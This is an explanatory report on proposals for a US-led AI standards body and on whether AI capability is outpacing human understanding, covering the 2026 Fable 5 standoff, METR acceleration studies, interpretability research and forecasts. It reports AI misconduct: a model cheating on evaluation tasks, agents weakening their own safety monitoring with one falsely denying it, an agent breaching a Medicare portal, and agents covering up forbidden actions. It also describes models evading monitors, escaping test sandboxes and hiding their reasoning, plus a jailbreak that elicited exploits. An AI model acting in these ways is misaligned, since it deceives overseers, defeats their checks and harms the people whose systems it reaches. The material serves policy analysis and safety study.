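# Proposals for a US-led global AI watchdog, and the gap between AI progress and human understanding of it

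## What has been proposed and what prompted it

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to set up a body that would test the most advanced AI models before their release. Google DeepMind is Google's AI research company and develops the Gemini models. His essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, mainly argues that "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He blames a commercial and geopolitical race that denies developers the time to get safety right, and notes that experts disagree about what comes next. He also thinks that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. Because so much is uncertain and so much is at stake, he argues for "cautious optimism", which means continuing to build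 AI under public policy that rewards responsibility as well as speed.

Demis Hassabis proposes a new Standards Body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) describes FINRA as a nonprofit that regulates American brokers, is funded by them, and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would likewise pay most of the Standards Body's costs. At first, they would voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could offer it in the US market. If the danger looked serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown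 in development among the leading companies.

The phrase "US-led global AI watchdog" comes from the headline of an Axios interview published the same day, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, not from Hassabis himself, and is broader than what his essay proposes. Hassabis describes an American body that would answer to the American government and have power over the American market. He calls this a "strong starting point for creating shared international standards" and hopes that other countries will then agree on how to manage the worst risks. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) more accurately calls it a "US-led standards body". Still, the plan would reach beyond American companies from the start, because the rules could apply to any sufficiently capable model, regardless of where it was made.

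### Frontier models and their testers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, analyse genetic data and answer a schoolchild's questions, so nobody can infer its dangers from its intended use, as one might with a drug or a drone. A definition that named particular models would be out of date within months as more capable models appeared. Hassabis would therefore class a model as frontier-class if it passed certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The Standards Body would choose the set and update it regularly. Any organisation with a frontier-class model would be a frontier lab. Startups and university groups whose models fell below the thresholds would be exempt.

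The frontier labs most relevant here are Google DeepMind, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai also build highly capable systems, and they publish many of them as open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, after which no one can recall them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a new flagship model, describes an evaluation done before release. OpenAI tested how far Sol could get, working alone, in attacking the Chromium and Firefox web browsers. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble them into a complete working attack under the test conditions. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached "Cyber Critical", a threshold of measured ability above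 which the company's safety policy applies extra rules. The company also conceded that no such threshold can capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

Other evaluations test a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block what looks harmful. Testers called red-teamers play the attacker and search for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The June 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government was largely about this distinction.

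The US government's own AI tester is a small unit of the Commerce Department, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name it still had during the events of the summer of 2026. Its official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name reflects an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Donald Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

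CAISI works by voluntary agreement with developers. It concentrates on demonstrable risks, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also assesses Chinese models for security flaws and foreign influence. Its published list of tasks does not give it the power to stop a release. In June 2026, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which cover tests before and after deployment.

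Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work. It tests frontier models, publishes research on them and sometimes runs joint tests with CAISI. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). According to the same report, by November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST has since continued to post draft guidance in CAISI's name.

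### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

On its first day in office, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government. It then kept its distance from the labs for more than a year, until the arrival of an Anthropic model called Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own to share Mythos with only a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its skill at finding security flaws in software made wider distribution too risky. These organisations got access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work that about 200 firms had joined by early June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The same ability to find flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them.

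Officials spent the spring working out a response and consulted Anthropic, among others. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to build a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. A week later, before agencies had built the scheme, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

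At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would have to switch off both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

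The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that when it repeated the exercise, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion because its best product was off the market, but the government's letter contained no evidence against it. Anthropic reports one outside check, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the strengthened set that followed, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily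 strong".

The episode suggests that pre-release testing is not enough on its own, because Fable 5 had already been through it. In the weeks before launch, the US government and AISI helped red-team the safeguards as part of an effort that took thousands of hours, and none of the testers found a universal jailbreak. But nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic said that developers have no common standard for deciding which findings are urgent, and that governments have none for deciding when to act. This is a small example of the gap Hassabis writes about, although the missing knowledge here was how to grade a finding rather than how the model works inside.

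Two and a half weeks of negotiation followed. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this helped reduce friction. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to the company that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

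Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

OpenAI was by then in a similar position. It announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the date of Lutnick's letter, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners, around 20 according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The request followed concerns at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, and officials were to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration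 cites national security concerns* (2026). OpenAI said in the announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company. That may well be the formal position under the June order, but OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market with a single letter, and it had little reason to risk refusing.

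Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Without published criteria or a means of appeal, a government can favour one company over another and need not explain why. Anthropic had a narrower complaint: it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that no statute set out a transparent process.

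### The timing of the essay

Hassabis published his plan five days after GPT-5.6 became available to the public. He told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic had been "a bit of a wake-up call" and that regulation now had to become more systematic. But his plan predated the crackdown. He had spent months briefing the administration, the heads of rival labs and European officials, so the events of June explain the plan's timing, and probably its warm reception, better than its contents. He also called present-day cyber risks "warning shots" and said that within 18 months the same abilities, along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones, could be present in open models beyond any government's control. He wanted the new body to be operating before the end of 2026.

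Hassabis said the other lab leaders broadly agreed with him. Amodei had already called for binding rules, though from a federal agency resembling the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they may fly. Within a week, Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, found that the idea was gaining momentum and asked whether it was a good one. One reason to ask is that Google DeepMind, which Hassabis leads, would be among the first labs to come under the Standards Body, and Google would presumably be among its larger funders. The essay is therefore partly an attempt by a future regulated company to shape its regulator.

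Setting up a watchdog means settling several matters that officials and companies improvised in June. One is what to test and which results should count as failure, which weeks of red-teaming did not settle for Fable 5. Another is who pays for the testing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards, which suggests how hard it would be to match that work on CAISI's budget, but a tester funded by the labs must be able to fail their products. Someone must also have the authority to overrule a company that wants to release a model anyway; in June the commerce secretary exercised that authority through export controls. If the body is to be global, other countries will also need a reason to comply with standards written in Washington, where the most recent intervention began by cutting off every non-American user.

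## How far understanding lags behind capability

Hassabis's claim that progress is outpacing understanding is hard to check because "understanding" can mean explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings, predicting what a model will do in an untested situation, or foreseeing what the next models will be able to do. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at the others. For example, a developer with long experience of a model may predict its answers well without knowing how it produces them.

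As of December 2026, the evidence shows a widening gap only in predicting what models will do. Developers monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which reveals less as models improve. Research on models' internals made real progress in the autumn of 2026, but nobody has a measure that would show whether it is keeping up with the models. Forecasts of AI progress differ by more than 20 years, and the speed of recent progress surprised many forecasters, but nobody has shown that forecasts are getting worse.

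### The pace of progress

The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

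METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

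That number depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so outsiders see a slower trend than the company does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

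METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

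Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers have to rely on the judgement of people who saw the evidence, and on an index that supports that judgement less firmly. The redacted evidence did not settle the matter either, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

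In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to improve algorithms for the pace of capability growth to double. Cotra works at METR but neither took part in the study nor saw the unredacted version. The calculation treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each had supplied half of the old pace and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the old pace, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

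Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain needs nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The two figures are close, but the calculation makes a simple assumption at every step, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

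Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic was slow to recognise what its models could do, despite having the best view of them.

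#### Time horizons and doubling times

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt them first, and for most tasks the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

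p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is one half, which equals e^(a/b). A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a task much faster than the two hours a person would need, and its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

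The doubling time comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, plotted against its release date. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. For example, if the horizon grew from one hour to eight hours in 390 days, it doubled three times, so the doubling time was 130 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over its whole record since 2019, and 130.8 days for models since 2023. The second rate is almost sevenfold growth a year. METR's older, smaller set of tasks had given 165.3 days for the same recent period, so changing the tasks made progress look about a quarter faster.

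A constant doubling time also does not mean that each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A doubling within the 2-to-30-minute range represents less progress than one below or above it.

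By mid-2026 the test was nearly too easy to measure the best models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR could not give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

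METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding correct answers. That works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but much less well where success is vague or slow to confirm.

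Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark trend is a poor guide to performance on real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of the internal research tasks their models can complete. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR gives several reasons to expect a difference: its tasks are self-contained, need no knowledge of an existing project and have clear success criteria, and performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole. These findings don't contradict the doubling at Anthropic, which also concerns well-specified tasks, but they do mean that capability is advancing rapidly mainly on tasks that a machine can grade.

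### Explaining a model from its internals

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose parameters come from training rather than from a programmer. Its basic units, called neurons, each combine numbers from earlier in the network into a single number, the neuron's activation, which affects what happens later. Engineers can read all these numbers but lack an account of what they mean.

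Interpretability researchers try to supply that account. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of the aim by Elhage and colleagues, who compare the work to turning a compiled computer program back into source code that people can read. They hoped this would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones, and perhaps even help researchers anticipate problems in models not yet built.

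Early researchers looked at what makes each neuron fire, meaning produce a strong activation. They found that some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image-recognition model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts to store than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. This is mathematically possible because a space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but a great many that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, with a little interference between concepts.

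If that is what networks do, researchers can learn almost nothing from a single neuron, because it takes part in many concepts. They must first disentangle the concepts, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rewrite the network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary of learned features. Researchers then study these features instead of the neurons, with no guarantee that the second model is faithful to the first.

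*The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic had by then found more than 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models, but Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

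#### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped to find the original evidence for superposition, argued that he and others had misread that evidence. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on flaws in the network's architecture and on weak tools. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons there were easy to interpret.

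Cammarata finds something similar in language models. He treats a neuron's strong positive and negative activations as two "poles", since they can do different things. In the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Many jobs that seem unrelated turn out to be connected. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and says his estimates for Qwen3-32B depend on the threshold for a weak activation and on what counts as one job.

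Two sets of experiments soon gave the idea firmer support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the network, the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also imitate the neuron's activity well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

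The other experiments, by two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model, for example, promotes the name John in two unrelated contexts: references to the writer of the fourth Gospel and to John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Facts seem to be spread over many neurons, as earlier work had found, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so researchers can still read them.

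Nobody has a credible figure for how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain. The 90% is only the share of neuron poles with one main job in a single model, and the 73% comes from replacing neurons individually. To explain behaviour, researchers would also need to know how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer, and how the attention layers, which move information between words, contribute to it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to Newsroom America. Hilton and Cammarata are probably counting different things. Researchers can know the main job of most neurons and still be unable to explain why the model lied to a user on a particular day.

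It is unclear whether models become easier to understand as they grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss each time. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, or piece of text. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose, with the largest Gemma 3 model requiring about twenty times as many as the smallest. A full explanation of one step in a large model therefore has many more parts, even if each part is readable. The neuron studies also cover open-weight models, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods would work on the labs' unpublished architectures.

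Over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of explaining models completely and towards work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now puts much of its effort into monitoring for misbehaviour that the models do not put into words and finding the causes of past incidents. This is a sensible response to urgent problems, but it leaves fewer people working on complete explanations. Knowledge of models' internals grew quickly in 2026, from a very low base, but nobody can yet say whether it is falling further behind capability.

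### Predicting what a model will do

Developers release models before they can fully explain them. They test a model before release, knowing that it may behave differently when tested, and monitor it afterwards. Much of this depends on visible reasoning, the text that a model writes while working through a problem. If the model is planning to cheat or cause harm, the plan will often appear in this text before the model acts, and a person or another AI system can catch it.

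Reading a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less useful way to monitor it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better than earlier models at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain a program. Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the models were following instructions and the sandboxes were weak, the result is evidence of what the models can do, but not strong evidence of what they would choose to do. The institute concluded that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading visible reasoning.

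The developers report the same trend in their own products. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lindsey. Reporting this goes against the companies' commercial interest, which makes the findings more credible. The findings also track one measurable property across model generations, and there is no such evidence for the other two kinds of understanding.

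An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026), suggests that the trend will be hard to reverse. It found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Better pretraining is one of the main ways labs make models more capable. If the connection holds, developers will see less and less of their models' reasoning as a side effect of ordinary progress.

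Reading a model's activations directly could make up for some of this loss, because the model still computes even when it doesn't write out its reasoning. So far the tools are useful but limited. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons in open-weight models detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, so a tester who only asked the model questions might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

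#### What went wrong in 2026

Failures of prediction have already had consequences outside the laboratory. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Most of the cases were from May or June. In June one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

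On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this might be a "benign" form of over-persistence, in which an agent removes whatever stands between it and completing its task, but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News. The company therefore could not say with confidence whether the agents were over-persistent and needed clearer limits on what they may change, or were deliberately avoiding oversight, which would be a much more serious problem.

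Anthropic has had similar trouble. Lindsey refers to cyberattacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and systems, and to attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The published cases show that developers were running agents whose behaviour they had not foreseen and, in the October case, could not fully explain afterwards. The number of cases is not reliable evidence of a trend, because companies can report more incidents when they look harder or become more open.

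### Foreseeing the next models

Forecasts of AI progress differ so widely that policymakers have very little to plan around. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

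The Forecasting Research Institute had polled a much broader panel in April and May, asking when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events), according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

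The wording of the questions does not obviously explain the difference. The panel's milestone is easier in one respect, because it sets the bar at the 90th percentile instead of at the top experts, but stricter in another, because AI must clear the bar in every such occupation, and falling short in just one would delay the date. Timing explains some of the difference. The panel answered several months before METR published its findings about Anthropic, while the AI Futures Project updated mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. Nobody knows whether the same evidence would move the panel's dates by a few years or by twenty.

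The acceleration surprised people who study it closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which faster research produces better AI and better AI speeds up research again, leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends on the acceleration compounding, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop it.

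Observers disagree about whether AI progress is running ahead of past forecasts. Mowshowitz puts the speed-up of research several months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. Naam compares the same scenario with the tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that its estimate of their length was more than a hundred times too high. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the rate of improvement on benchmarks and Naam the work that models can finish without help. But the two comparisons lead to opposite expectations of what models will be able to do by the end of 2027. Showing that forecasts are getting worse would require a series of comparable forecasts scored against what happened, and METR's trouble in measuring the strongest models makes that scoring harder.

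### Using AI to close the gap

If AI speeds up capability research, it might also speed up the research needed to understand and control models, and there is some evidence that it does. AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions at Goodfire, on a scale that human researchers could not match by hand. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents working at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

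The results cover only failures that were already "well-characterized", as the title says. Someone had identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so an agent could try a remedy, check the score and try again. Models have improved fastest in coding and mathematics, where the same conditions hold. The results also come from small models, and a remedy that works on a small model may fail on a frontier model that is better at concealing its reasoning.

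Models are much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is about two standard deviations above that, so even the best result is only weak evidence of any skill. Newer models did no better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two of them scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

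METR's judgment tasks are further evidence of this, since its staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed. This weakness presumably slows capability research too, because choosing a promising direction takes judgment. But labs can make a lot of progress on capability by raising scores on existing tests. Safety researchers more often have to notice a problem that no test covers, as OpenAI did when its agents weakened their own monitoring, and for now people still do most of that work.

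## Whether the lag justifies a watchdog

A gap between what AI models can do and what people understand about them is not in itself a reason to create a regulator. The full argument for a watchdog has four premises:

1. The capabilities of frontier models are growing faster than people's understanding of them.
2. Poorly understood models can cause large or irreversible harm.
3. Companies in a race will not wait for understanding to catch up.
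4. An outside body can either buy time or speed up understanding.

Hassabis says that capability is outpacing understanding. He blames the AI race, and writes that people can deal with the technical risks "only if we give ourselves the time and space", which they are not doing now. He mostly leaves the rest of the argument implicit. He lists cyber, biological and nuclear threats and the problem of controlling systems that improve themselves, but does not explain how a lack of understanding would lead to any of them. He also assumes that testing would help, and says little about how to understand the models better, apart from encouraging labs to fund safety research.

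### How well the premises hold

The evidence that the gap is widening is good only for people's ability to predict what models will do, but that is enough for the argument for a watchdog. The argument does not even depend on the gap widening, because a gap of constant size becomes more dangerous as models become able to do more damage.

A model that could help someone make a pathogen would be dangerous even if researchers could explain every neuron in it. Ignorance adds to the danger because developers may not know that the model has this ability, whether its safeguards will hold, or what it will do when it works alone. The incidents of 2026 show that unforeseen behaviour is common, but large harm from it remains a forecast, since even the Medicare breach had only minor direct effects. Irreversibility is easier to establish than large harm, at least for open-weight models. Hassabis told Axios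 that he also expects risks from the labs' more powerful proprietary models, but a company can switch those off, as Anthropic did in June.

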